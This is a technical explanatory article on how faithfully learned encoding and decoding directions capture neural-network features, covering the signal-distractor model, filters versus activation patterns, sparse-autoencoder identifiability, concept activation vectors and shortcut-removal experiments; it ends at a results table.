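# Faithfulness of learned encoding and decoding directions in neural networks

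## How a layer writes and reads a feature

The faithfulness of learned encoding and decoding directions is how closely two vectors, learned for one feature of a neural network, match the way the network writes and reads that feature. A feature, or concept, is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "sky" in a photograph or "is in French" in a text. These representations form during training, and interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have to infer them afterwards. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) lists several uses for this knowledge, including measuring how a concept affects predictions, debugging a network and correcting faulty behaviour.

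### Activations, inner products and angles

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. Depending on the network, a layer produces one activation for the whole input, or one for each patch of an image or each token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. An activation of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space.

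The basic operation on such vectors is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results: u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d. When v has length 1, the inner product is how far u extends along v. When the inner product is zero, the vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles. An artificial neuron computes the inner product of its weights and the previous layer's activation, so this is also how a network reads information from its own activations.

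Dividing the inner product by the two lengths leaves only the angle between the vectors. The result is the cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. Even a high cosine can leave a large angle between two vectors. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees, 0.9 to 26 degrees, and 0.7 to 46 degrees, which is about halfway to a right angle. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal. A bound used in a proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) implies that two random vectors of plus and minus signs in 1,000 dimensions have a cosine beyond ±0.2 less than five times in a billion. A cosine of 0.2, which corresponds to 78 degrees, can therefore be strong evidence that two directions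 are related.

### Features as directions

Early evidence that directions carry meaning came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though one fixed direction stood for gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised a general form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Deciding whether a photograph shows a sky takes a highly nonlinear computation, but the hypothesis concerns only how the layers store the result. Elhage and colleagues argue that linear storage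 suits neural networks because a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly stored feature in a single step.

Researchers dispute how widely the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, under which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, under which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. The survey proposes stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. The result can depend even on how the feature is worded. In a network trained on records of the board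 game Othello, a linear readout distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Encoding and decoding directions make sense only for features in those settings.

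A space of d dimensions has only d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for storing more features than the network has dimensions, along directions that are only nearly orthogonal. The number of such directions grows exponentially with d. Their overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature also produces a weak reading for every other feature whose direction overlaps with its own. In their small trained networks, superposition appeared when features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Given five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbours in a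 regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one feature's direction picks up 31% of its neighbour's strength.

### The signal-distractor model

Reading a feature is harder than writing it, since an activation mixes the feature with everything else that the layer holds. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, analysed this problem for brain recordings, where every sensor picks up many sources at once. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, carried the analysis over to artificial networks, and Doumanoglou and colleagues extended it to many concepts at once. In their version, an activation x has three parts:

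x = S a + D b + c

The columns of the matrix S are the encoding directions s₁, s₂ and so on, with one unit vector for each feature. The vector a holds the signal values, which measure how strongly each feature is present. The columns of D are directions of noise and other unrelated variation, and b gives the amount of each. The offset c is the same for every activation. A distractor for a feature is anything that varies in the activation without carrying that feature. Noise is a distractor for "sky", and so is "boat", even though "boat" has its own column in S.

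Writing feature i means adding aᵢ sᵢ to the activation. Reading it means getting the number aᵢ back out of x. A decoding direction wᵢ, also known as a filter, does so with one inner product if it satisfies two conditions:

- wᵢ · sᵢ = 1.
- wᵢ is orthogonal to everything else that varies, that is, to all the other columns of S and to all the columns of D.

Taking the inner product of wᵢ with both sides of the model removes all but two terms on the right, leaving wᵢ · x = aᵢ + wᵢ · c. Since wᵢ · c is constant, the difference between two activations' readings is exactly the difference between their signal values. For this reason, Doumanoglou and colleagues read a concept relative to a reference point, such as the average activation.

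An exact filter does not always exist. If the other directions span the whole space, as they do in superposition, the only vector orthogonal to them all is the zero vector, which reads nothing. In the pentagon, a filter orthogonal to one of the four other features still responds to the remaining three. Such a network can at best keep the unwanted inner products small, and Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions that takes. For a layer that stores m features, of which at most k are active at a time, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to recover every signal value by inner products within a fixed error, and the layer needs nearly that many. Nonlinear recovery methods need only about k log(m/k). The number of features can thus grow exponentially with the number of dimensions under either kind of readout, but linear readout allows far fewer features to be active at once.

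### An example in two dimensions

Take a feature with encoding direction s = (1, 0), and a single distractor of length 1 at an angle t to it, d = (cos t, sin t). The second condition makes w perpendicular to d, and the first condition sets its length. The solution is

w = (1, −cot t), with cos(w, s) = sin t.

At 45 degrees, w is (1, −1). Suppose that an activation contains 3 units of the feature and 2 units of the distractor, which puts it at (4.41, 1.41). The inner product with w is 3, the correct signal value. Reading along s gives 4.41, because s also responds to the part of the distractor that lies along it. The vectors s and w form a perfect pair here, and yet their cosine similarity is only 0.71. Other angles give the following values:

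| Angle t of the distractor | w | Length of w | cos(w, s) | Angle between w and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 60° | (1, −0.58) | 1.15 | 0.87 | 30° |
| 45° | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 30° | (1, −1.73) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 10° | (1, −5.67) | 5.76 | 0.17 | 80° |

Haufe and colleagues describe an earlier example of the 45-degree case. One sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first isolates the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Reading these weights as a map of the signal would place half of it at the second sensor, where there is none. As a warning, they give the example of a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut.

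Kindermans and colleagues use the same numbers to show that the distractor largely determines which way a filter points. The filter w has to rotate with the distractor, but if s rotates, w can keep its direction and compensate through its length and sign. A filter alone therefore does not determine the encoding direction. For w = (1, −1), the vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, −1) all satisfy w · s = 1, and choosing among them requires data on how activations vary. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) fitted linear classifiers to two-dimensional data and found that the weight vector turned away from the true concept direction as they rotated the distractor.

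For any pair with w · s = 1, the cosine similarity equals 1/(‖w‖ ‖s‖). Since s has length 1, a low cosine means a long filter. A long filter magnifies random noise that is equally strong in all directions, nearly sixfold in the 10-degree case, and the exact conditions don't account for this. Where such noise matters, a shorter filter that points closer to s and lets some of the distractor through can give smaller errors overall. Haufe and colleagues describe a filter as a trade-off between amplifying the signal and suppressing everything else. A filter trained on noisy data may therefore differ from the ideal w without being bad.

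The two directions coincide only if s is orthogonal to every other feature and distractor, as in the first row of the table. A layer can still work well when this condition is far from met. Garg and colleagues construct large sets of features in which each feature's encoding direction is almost orthogonal to its own decoding direction, while the encoding directions of different features all point nearly the same way. Linear reading still succeeds because each decoding direction is nearly orthogonal to the encoding directions of the other features. The construction needs long vectors, because when every vector has a length close to 1 and the reading error is small, a feature's two directions must be almost identical.

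### What each direction is for

The decoding direction w shows where a feature is present. Taking the inner product of w with the activation of each image patch, and applying a threshold, produces a map of the patches that contain, say, a boat. The map doesn't show whether later layers use "boat" for anything. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and point out that a successful readout is evidence only that the representation has formed.

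The encoding direction s is the direction in which the activation changes when the feature varies. To test s, researchers add a multiple of it to the activation, run the rest of the network and compare the output with the original. If s is right, the intervention changes the feature's signal value and nothing else in the activation.

In the two-dimensional example, reading with s instead of w adds an error of b cos t to the result, where b is the amount of the distractor. Writing with w instead of s causes larger errors. The vector w equals (1/sin² t) s − (cos t/sin² t) d. When t is 45 degrees, adding w to an activation raises the feature by 2 and lowers the distractor by 1.41. When t is 10 degrees, it raises the feature by 33 and lowers the distractor by almost as much, so an experimenter who attributed the resulting change in output to the feature alone would be badly wrong.

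*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a more abstract argument. It studies activations that a network converts into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do when they choose the next word. A probe, a filter fitted to detect a concept, is an operation on activations and belongs to a different space from them. The paper calls adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch", which is harmless only if the space is Euclidean. When the researchers steered the language model Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verb forms by adding the probe directly, some probability shifted to unrelated words such as "to" along the way.

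### The names in sparse autoencoders

Work on sparse autoencoders reverses the terms "encoding" and "decoding" as used here. These autoencoders are small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active units, or latents, out of many. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The inner product of the encoder vector with the activation determines whether the latent is active and how strongly, so the encoder vector reads and corresponds to the decoding direction w. The autoencoder then adds the decoder vector to its reconstruction in proportion to the latent's strength, so the decoder vector writes and corresponds to the encoding direction s. For this reason, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as the pair of vectors.

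The clash comes from a difference in viewpoint. For Haufe and colleagues, encoding is the step by which a variable enters the measured data. An autoencoder starts from the measured data, here the activation, and its encoder turns them into a code. Other authors have added names of their own:

| Where the names occur | Encoding direction s | Decoding direction w |
|---|---|---|
| Haufe and colleagues | activation pattern | extraction filter |
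| Kindermans and colleagues | pattern, signal direction | filter, weight vector |
| Doumanoglou and colleagues | signal direction, concept embedding | filter, concept detector |
| Garg and colleagues | representation vector | probe vector |
| Sparse autoencoders | decoder vector | encoder vector |

In practice, a latent's encoding and decoding vectors differ. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.57 between them, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. The similarity was lower for latents that closely resembled another latent. We would expect this from the two-dimensional example, where a filter has to turn further from s to avoid a closer neighbour.

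## What makes a pair of directions faithful

Suppose that a method has learned two vectors for one feature: ŝ as the encoding direction and ŵ as the decoding direction. Calling this pair faithful can mean four different things:

- Correct encoding: ŝ points the way the network writes the feature.
- Correct reading: ŵ returns the feature's signal value, apart from a constant offset.
- A matched pair: the value that ŵ reads is the one that the network writes along ŝ, so the activation moves along ŝ as the reading rises.
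- Actual use: later layers read the feature and act on it.

Doumanoglou and colleagues call a pair of directions faithful when the encoding and decoding directions match each other. Researchers can check for a match without knowing the true directions, by observing how activations move as the reading changes. Checking whether the encoding or the reading is correct would require knowing the true directions, which are usually unknown for a real network.

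### How each claim can fail alone

Take "boat" with encoding direction (1, 0), and "water" at 45 degrees to it. The correct filter for "boat" is then (1, −1), as in the earlier example. A learned pair can go wrong in one respect while the other three claims hold:

- Only the encoding is wrong. Boats usually appear on water, so the two signal values tend to rise together. The filter (1, −1) still reads "boat" correctly, but as its reading rises, the activations move along a mixture of the two directions. A method that follows them learns the mixture as ŝ. If both values rise equally, ŝ is off by 22.5 degrees.
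- Only the reading is wrong. Suppose that boats and water vary independently, and that a sparse autoencoder has learned both vectors correctly. Its latent also has a threshold of 2, below which the output is zero. It then gives the same output for 1 unit of "boat" as for none.
- Only the match is wrong. A method that learns its encoding and decoding directions separately could combine the encoding direction of "boat" with the filter for "water". Each vector is right for one feature, but they belong to different features.
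- Only the use is missing. If every neuron in the next layer has weights proportional to (0, 1), adding "boat" to the activation changes nothing downstream. The pair correctly describes a feature that the network stores and then ignores.

Detecting a feature is also easier than estimating its value accurately. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with three concepts, whose signal values lay between 0 and 5. When they removed the part of the training objective that pushes each filter to be orthogonal to the other concepts' encoding directions, the filters still detected every concept perfectly. However, the root-mean-square error of the signal values rose from 0.06 to 0.31, and the estimated encoding directions got worse.

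### Reconstruction, interpretability and influence

Researchers often measure other properties of learned directions, such as how accurately they rebuild the activations. A simple rotation shows why accurate reconstruction is weak evidence of faithfulness. Let s₁ and s₂ be orthogonal unit vectors for "boat" and "sky", and turn both by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and r₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

The new vectors rebuild every activation exactly, since

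a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂, with c₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and c₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2.

But each new vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the one it replaced. An activation with 3 units of "boat" and no "sky" gives readings of 2.12 and −2.12, so both new vectors respond to a boat. The rotated vectors can even form matched pairs. Each can serve as its own filter because they are orthogonal. If the two features vary independently and by equal amounts, the activations move along r₁ on average as the reading from r₁ rises.

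Measuring a direction's influence on the output doesn't reveal the error either. Suppose the network's score for "seaside" is a₁ + a₂. Adding one unit of either correct direction, s₁ or s₂, to an activation raises the score by 1, while adding one unit of the wrong direction, r₁, raises it by 1.41.

It may also be easy to interpret. People who looked at the images with the highest readings along r₁ would see boats under open skies and could reasonably label the direction "seaside". Conversely, a network may use features that people have no word for, and a faithful direction for such a feature would look uninterpretable.

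In real networks, too, the more influential of two sets of directions can be the less interpretable one. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared several sets of directions in ResNet18, an image classifier. Principal components, which are orthogonal directions chosen to capture as much variance as possible, had an average influence of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a precision of only 0.26 as concept detectors. Directions from one version of their own method had a precision of 0.82 and an influence of 0.58. Neither score measures how close a set is to the directions that the network uses.

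### When the data allow only one answer

The same is true of angles other than 45 degrees. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing the encoding directions S by SQ⁻¹ and the signal values a by Qa leaves every activation unchanged. Finding the true directions therefore requires assumptions about the signal values. A model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one solution.

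Even an identifiable model does not determine the order, scale or sign of its features. Multiplying an encoding direction by a nonzero number and dividing its signal value by the same number leaves their product unchanged, and a negative number flips both signs. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a solution "essentially unique" if only order and scaling are undetermined. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, adds a constant shift, which can move between the signal values and the offset. These ambiguities are mostly harmless. Giving every encoding direction length 1 fixes the scale, and requiring signal values to be non-negative fixes the sign.

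Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the signal values vary independently. If a₁ and a₂ are both uniformly distributed around zero, the points in a plot of a₁ against a₂ fill a square. After the 45-degree rotation, the square stands on one corner, and the new coordinates depend on each other because c₂ must be near zero when c₁ is near its maximum. The independence assumption therefore rules out the rotation. But if a₁ and a₂ follow Gaussian distributions with equal variance, the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and c₁ and c₂ are independent too. *σ-PCA* (2023) describes this case as having no favoured directions. A classic theorem gives the exact condition for ICA to be identifiable when there are as many sources as dimensions and the mixing matrix is invertible: at most one source can be Gaussian. This condition is both necessary and sufficient.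 Wang and Seigal (2024) extend the theorem in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*.

Forré shows how a method can exploit this. Excess kurtosis is a measure of a distribution's shape that is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. For independent signal values zⱼ with mean 0 and variance 1, and weights uⱼ whose squares add up to 1,

kurt(Σ uⱼzⱼ) = Σ uⱼ⁴ kurt(zⱼ).

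Along r₁ both weights are 0.71, and their fourth powers are 0.25. Two uniform sources therefore give a kurtosis of −0.6 along r₁, half as far from the Gaussian value of 0 as the kurtosis along s₁ or s₂. A search for the largest absolute kurtosis finds the true directions.

ICA can also work in superposition. If no source is Gaussian, any number of encoding directions can be identified as long as no two lie on the same line. Wang and Seigal show that if one source is Gaussian, almost all sets of up to d(d − 1)/2 directions in a d-dimensional space can still be identified. They also point out that when there are more sources than dimensions, recovering the directions no longer recovers the source values. In the pentagon from the previous section, ICA could find all five encoding directions correctly, but the five signals still couldn't be read correctly, because two numbers cannot determine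 five unrestricted values.

Independence is a strong assumption, because features such as boats and water tend to occur together. Sparse dictionary learning, the older field from which sparse autoencoders descend, assumes instead that each activation contains only a few features. The "dictionary" is the set of encoding directions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that at most k of m features are active at once, and that no two different sets of feature values with at most k active produce the same activation. Then, given enough varied samples, any dictionary that reconstructs the data with at most k active features matches the original up to order and scaling.

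With k = 1, this rules out the rotation, because rebuilding an activation that contains only "boat" takes one true direction but two rotated ones. If both features may be active in every activation, k is 2 and the rotated vectors also satisfy the limit. Most sparse autoencoders also forbid negative values, which excludes the reading of −2.12. That restriction isn't enough alone, because two vectors at −10 and 100 degrees can rebuild every activation between 0 and 90 degrees with non-negative values.

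One version of the guarantee requires k + 1 random samples for every possible combination of k features. For 1,000 features with 10 active at a time, that comes to more than 10²⁴ samples, although fewer may be enough in practice. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that the solution is still unique to within a small error when the data are noisy.

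Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove uniqueness even when the competing dictionaries differ in size. They assume that each activation contains at most K features, that every combination of K features occurs with varied strengths, and that no 2K directions come close to cancelling each other out. No dictionary that meets the last condition can then rebuild all activations exactly with fewer than K active features, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K. The researchers acknowledge that this strong a result could count as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, since sparse autoencoders trained on the same network often learn different features. They respond with a second theorem, under which a dictionary too small for all the features still recovers the most common ones. Consistent with this, about 70% of the directions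 in their autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger autoencoder they trained.

Features that always occur together break these guarantees. So do hierarchies, such as "jazz" and "music", where the narrower feature never occurs without the broader one. Peng and colleagues use an identity of this form, with p for the broader feature and q for the narrower one:

aₚsₚ + a_q s_q = (aₚ + a_q) sₚ + a_q (s_q − sₚ)

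Both sides use two directions and non-negative values, and the features are active on exactly the same inputs. But if sₚ and s_q are orthogonal unit vectors, the new direction for "jazz" has a cosine of 0.71 with the old one. The data determine when "jazz" is present but not its encoding direction.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well and still disagree about which latents are active. It also shows that both the directions and the encoder's readings are nearly unique if the reconstruction error is low, directions that are active together are nearly orthogonal, and features occur in varied combinations. In one synthetic test, separately trained autoencoders agreed on the encoding directions with a mean cosine similarity of 0.94, but their sets of active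 latents overlapped by only 49%.

A uniqueness theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the unique solution. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise the training loss when the autoencoder has enough latents and sparsity is so extreme that an activation almost never contains more than one feature. Language models are unlikely to be that sparse. All of these theorems concern only the activations, so sparse activations would still lead to s₁ and s₂ even if the next layer read along r₁ and r₂. Identifiability can support claims about encoding and reading, but evidence of use has to come from the rest of the network.

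### Features with no single direction

The uniqueness results assume that every feature has a single direction. Days of the week are an exception in some language models, which arrange them in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighboring days are 51 degrees apart, so a direction that points to Monday has a cosine of 0.62 with Tuesday and −0.22 with Wednesday. No single pair of vectors can therefore be faithful to "day of the week" as a whole. Researchers use the term "feature manifolds" for such curved or multidimensional features.

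In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small sparse autoencoders to reconstruct points on a circle, an example of a feature manifold. Each latent became active on its own arc, and together the arcs covered the circle. Adding latents made the arcs shorter and the loss slightly lower, and the loss could keep falling until there were dozens of latents. The number of arcs depends only on the size of the autoencoder, even though each latent may look like a separate feature.

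Tiling could also leave fewer latents for other features. In the researchers' mathematical model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when n latents represent it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller, common manifolds take up most of the latents, and the number of features found per latent approaches zero. In one simulation with a single manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

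In the same paper, Michaud and colleagues give what they call probably the strongest argument against their own worry. Every point on the circle was the same distance from the centre, but the strength of a real feature probably varies. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. These latents probably formed a set of axes for the feature's subspace, with one latent for each end of an axis.

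Evidence for heavy tiling in real networks is mixed. Heavy tiling should produce many latents with almost parallel decoder vectors. Michaud and colleagues found few of these in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. They found a meaningful fraction in autoencoders for the image network Inception-v1, but those latents may just be duplicates. They leave open whether autoencoders waste latents on manifolds on a large scale in practice.

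Even if they don't, the objection about single directions remains, since axes for a plane are still not a direction for "day of the week". Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) respond in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by judging groups of latents together. They say an autoencoder captures a manifold if a small fixed group of latents can rebuild all of it. They prove this is possible under suitable conditions, but find that autoencoders trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B spread each manifold over many more latents than it has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

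Bhalla and colleagues argue that this mismatch is no reason to reject sparse autoencoders, because different tilings can describe the same manifold equally well. This is a reasonable defence of the autoencoder as a whole, but it means abandoning the claim that each latent is faithful to its own feature. For a circular feature, the learned directions should span the plane that contains the circle. Two directions that do so can each have a cosine of 0.71 with a researcher's chosen axes without either being wrong.

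## Estimating the encoding direction of a labelled concept

Finding a feature's directions is much easier when the data is labelled. Given 500 photographs with a boat and 500 without, researchers know roughly what the signal value of "boat" is in each one, and only need to find the direction in which the activations move as that value changes. They often train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and use its weight vector as the concept's direction. This vector is a filter, so it gives the decoding direction. Getting the encoding direction takes one more step, which Haufe and colleagues worked out for brain recordings.

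### From a filter to a pattern

For one concept with signal value a, the signal-distractor model becomes x = a s + e, where e is everything else. Assume that e is uncorrelated with a. Then

cov[x, a] = s var[a] + cov[e, a] = s var[a],

and dividing by the variance gives

s = cov[x, a] / var[a].

Here cov[x, a] is the vector of covariances between a and each number in the activation. The formula amounts to fitting a separate straight line for each activation number, with a as the explanatory variable. A classifier instead predicts a from all the numbers at once.

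If a is unknown but a filter w is available, the reading w · x can take its place. Since cov[x, w · x] equals Cov(x) w, where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the activations, the formula becomes

s = Cov(x) w / (wᵀ Cov(x) w).

The denominator ensures that w · s = 1. Haufe and colleagues call s an activation pattern, and prove that every filter has exactly one pattern for which the remainder, x − (w · x)s, is uncorrelated with the reading. This is true even of bad filters, so the conversion always produces a pattern.

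With yes-or-no labels, the estimate simplifies to the difference between the mean activations of samples labelled 1 and samples labelled 0. Let m₁ and m₀ be these means, and let p be the fraction of samples with a = 1. Then cov[x, a] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) and var[a] = p(1 − p), so the estimate is m₁ − m₀.

Haufe and colleagues give an example with two measurement channels. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between the classes. As in the heartbeat example, the second channel helps cancel the noise in the first. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it gives twice as much weight to the channel that contains no information about the class. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which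 is the correct direction and is 63 degrees from the weights.

The difference of means gives (1, 0) without any classifier. Haufe and colleagues show that converting a filter fitted by ordinary least squares into a pattern always gives the covariance of the activations with the labels, so training such a classifier adds nothing to the estimate of the encoding direction. Other kinds of classifier can give slightly different patterns.

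They also ran a simulation with 64 channels and 100 datasets, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. Patterns computed from logistic-regression classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern, as did the covariance between the channels and the labels. The classifiers' weights reached only 0.44 without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and 0.65 or 0.76 with it, depending on the penalty. In real recordings of electrical activity on the scalp, where the true pattern was unknown, they checked whether each vector looked like the field of a single source in the brain. The field of the best-fitting source had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 with the filters.

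### The filters inside a network

Kindermans and colleagues applied the same idea to the neurons of an image classifier to find out what each neuron detects. A neuron's weights are a filter for this signal, but the filter alone doesn't determine the encoding direction. The researchers therefore tested each estimate by subtracting the estimated signal from the neuron's input and finding the linear readout of the remainder that best predicted the neuron's output. The score was 1 minus the correlation between this readout and the output, so a perfect estimate scores 1. Maximising the score gives the covariance formula again.

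Many neurons pass their output through a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, so their weights need to cancel distractors only when the output is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore also estimated two patterns per neuron, one from inputs that produce a positive output and one from all other inputs.

The researchers tested these estimates on VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. The weight vectors removed some of the information about the output in the first layer, but overall they scored little better than random directions. The fitted patterns scored better throughout the network. One pattern per neuron was usually enough in the convolutional layers, while two worked better in the last, fully connected layers. Part of this advantage is expected, because the researchers derived the patterns from the score, though they tested them on separate images.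 That doesn't explain the weight vectors' low scores, which suggest that structured distractors strongly affect the filters of real networks.

The simple formula did worse in a second test. The researchers used each kind of direction to rank small patches of an image by importance, then blanked out the patches in that order and measured the classifier's confidence. Confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, with the ranking based on two patterns per neuron. The ranking based on a single pattern did worse than even the one based on weight vectors. Evidently, one covariance computed over all inputs can be a poor description of a neuron that behaves differently on different inputs.

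### Concept activation vectors

Individual neurons rarely match the concepts people care about. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let users define a concept by example. To study "striped", a user collects photographs of striped objects, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random photographs. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets.

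Kim and colleagues used these vectors to measure how much a concept matters to a prediction. For each photograph of a zebra, they calculated the inner product of the "striped" vector with the gradient of the network's "zebra" score, which is positive if a small step along the vector would raise the score. The fraction of zebra photographs with a positive result is the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs"), and 0.5 counts as no influence. Since even a meaningless set of photographs yields some vector, they typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random photographs and kept only concepts whose scores differed significantly from 0.5.

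The method thus uses a filter as an encoding direction. The significance test offers little protection against this error. A distractor that changes the filter's direction will change it in much the same way in every run, so the scores can be consistent but wrong.

Pahde and colleagues proposed using the difference of means instead, which they call a pattern-CAV, and compared it with the older filter-CAVs. In their first toy experiment, the concept lay along the horizontal axis, and they multiplied all horizontal values by 1,000. The difference of means grows with the data and still points along the axis. The horizontal weight of a logistic-regression classifier shrinks by the same factor, because a smaller weight on a larger number gives the same prediction. If the fitted filter was (1, 0.05), 3 degrees from the concept's direction, the rescaling would change it to (0.001, 0.05), which is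 89 degrees away. Scaling the activations to a common range before fitting avoids the problem, but according to Pahde and colleagues, researchers often skip that step.

Their second toy experiment was the one with the rotating distractor. It adds noise of variance 1 along the direction (sin τ, cos τ) to background noise of variance σ² in both dimensions. Among filters that read the concept at the same strength, the one with the least noise in its reading is

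w = (1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)).

When τ is 45 degrees and σ² is 0.1, the filter is (1, −0.83), and its cosine similarity to the encoding direction is 0.77. Raising the background noise σ² to 0.5 turns the filter towards the encoding direction, and the cosine rises to 0.89. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and support vector machines (another common kind of linear classifier) favour such tilted filters over the encoding direction. The difference of means is on average (1, 0), the encoding direction, whatever the angle.

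### Paired images

Nobody knows the true direction in a trained network, so Pahde and colleagues constructed reference directions from pairs of images that differ in one concept. They added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and changed one body part, such as the beak, in computer-generated pictures of birds. The reference direction for each pair is the activation of the image with the concept minus the activation of the image without it. They averaged the cosine similarity between the learned vector and these reference directions.

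The patterns aligned significantly better with the reference than the filters did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets. The filters were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Scaling the activations beforehand brought the filters closer to the reference, but the patterns were still closer.

The reference is somewhat biased towards the pattern. Averaging the differences over all pairs gives a difference of means, so the experiment mainly tests how well unpaired images can replace paired ones. This is still worth testing, since most concepts don't come with paired images. The reference also includes every effect of the edit, which may be more than the one concept. For example, a timestamp covers some skin, and brightening an X-ray changes the whole image.

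### Effects on sensitivity tests and shortcut removal

A wrong direction matters most when researchers use it to draw conclusions or to change a network. Pahde and colleagues tested a simple linear model that ignored a concept completely, so its sensitivity to the concept should have been zero. The sensitivity measured with the pattern was zero for every angle of the distractor, while the sensitivity measured with the filter depended on the angle.

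They then trained networks to recognise ten classes of artificial birds, each defined by a single part, with all other parts chosen at random. The networks had to rely on the defining part, so the TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the distance from 0.5 was the largest possible with patterns and smaller with filters. In ResNet18, it was the largest possible with both. Because this measure ignores sign, a vector that pointed the wrong way would also score well.

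For the shortcut experiments, the researchers trained networks on data in which the timestamp appeared only on melanomas and the extra brightness only in one age group. The networks learned to use these artefacts as shortcuts. To remove a shortcut, they trained the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity along the artefact's direction. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and on test images that all contained the artefact.

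| Network | Artefact | With artefact: uncorrected | With artefact: best filter | With artefact: pattern | Clean: uncorrected | Clean: pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16 | Timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | Timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
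| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

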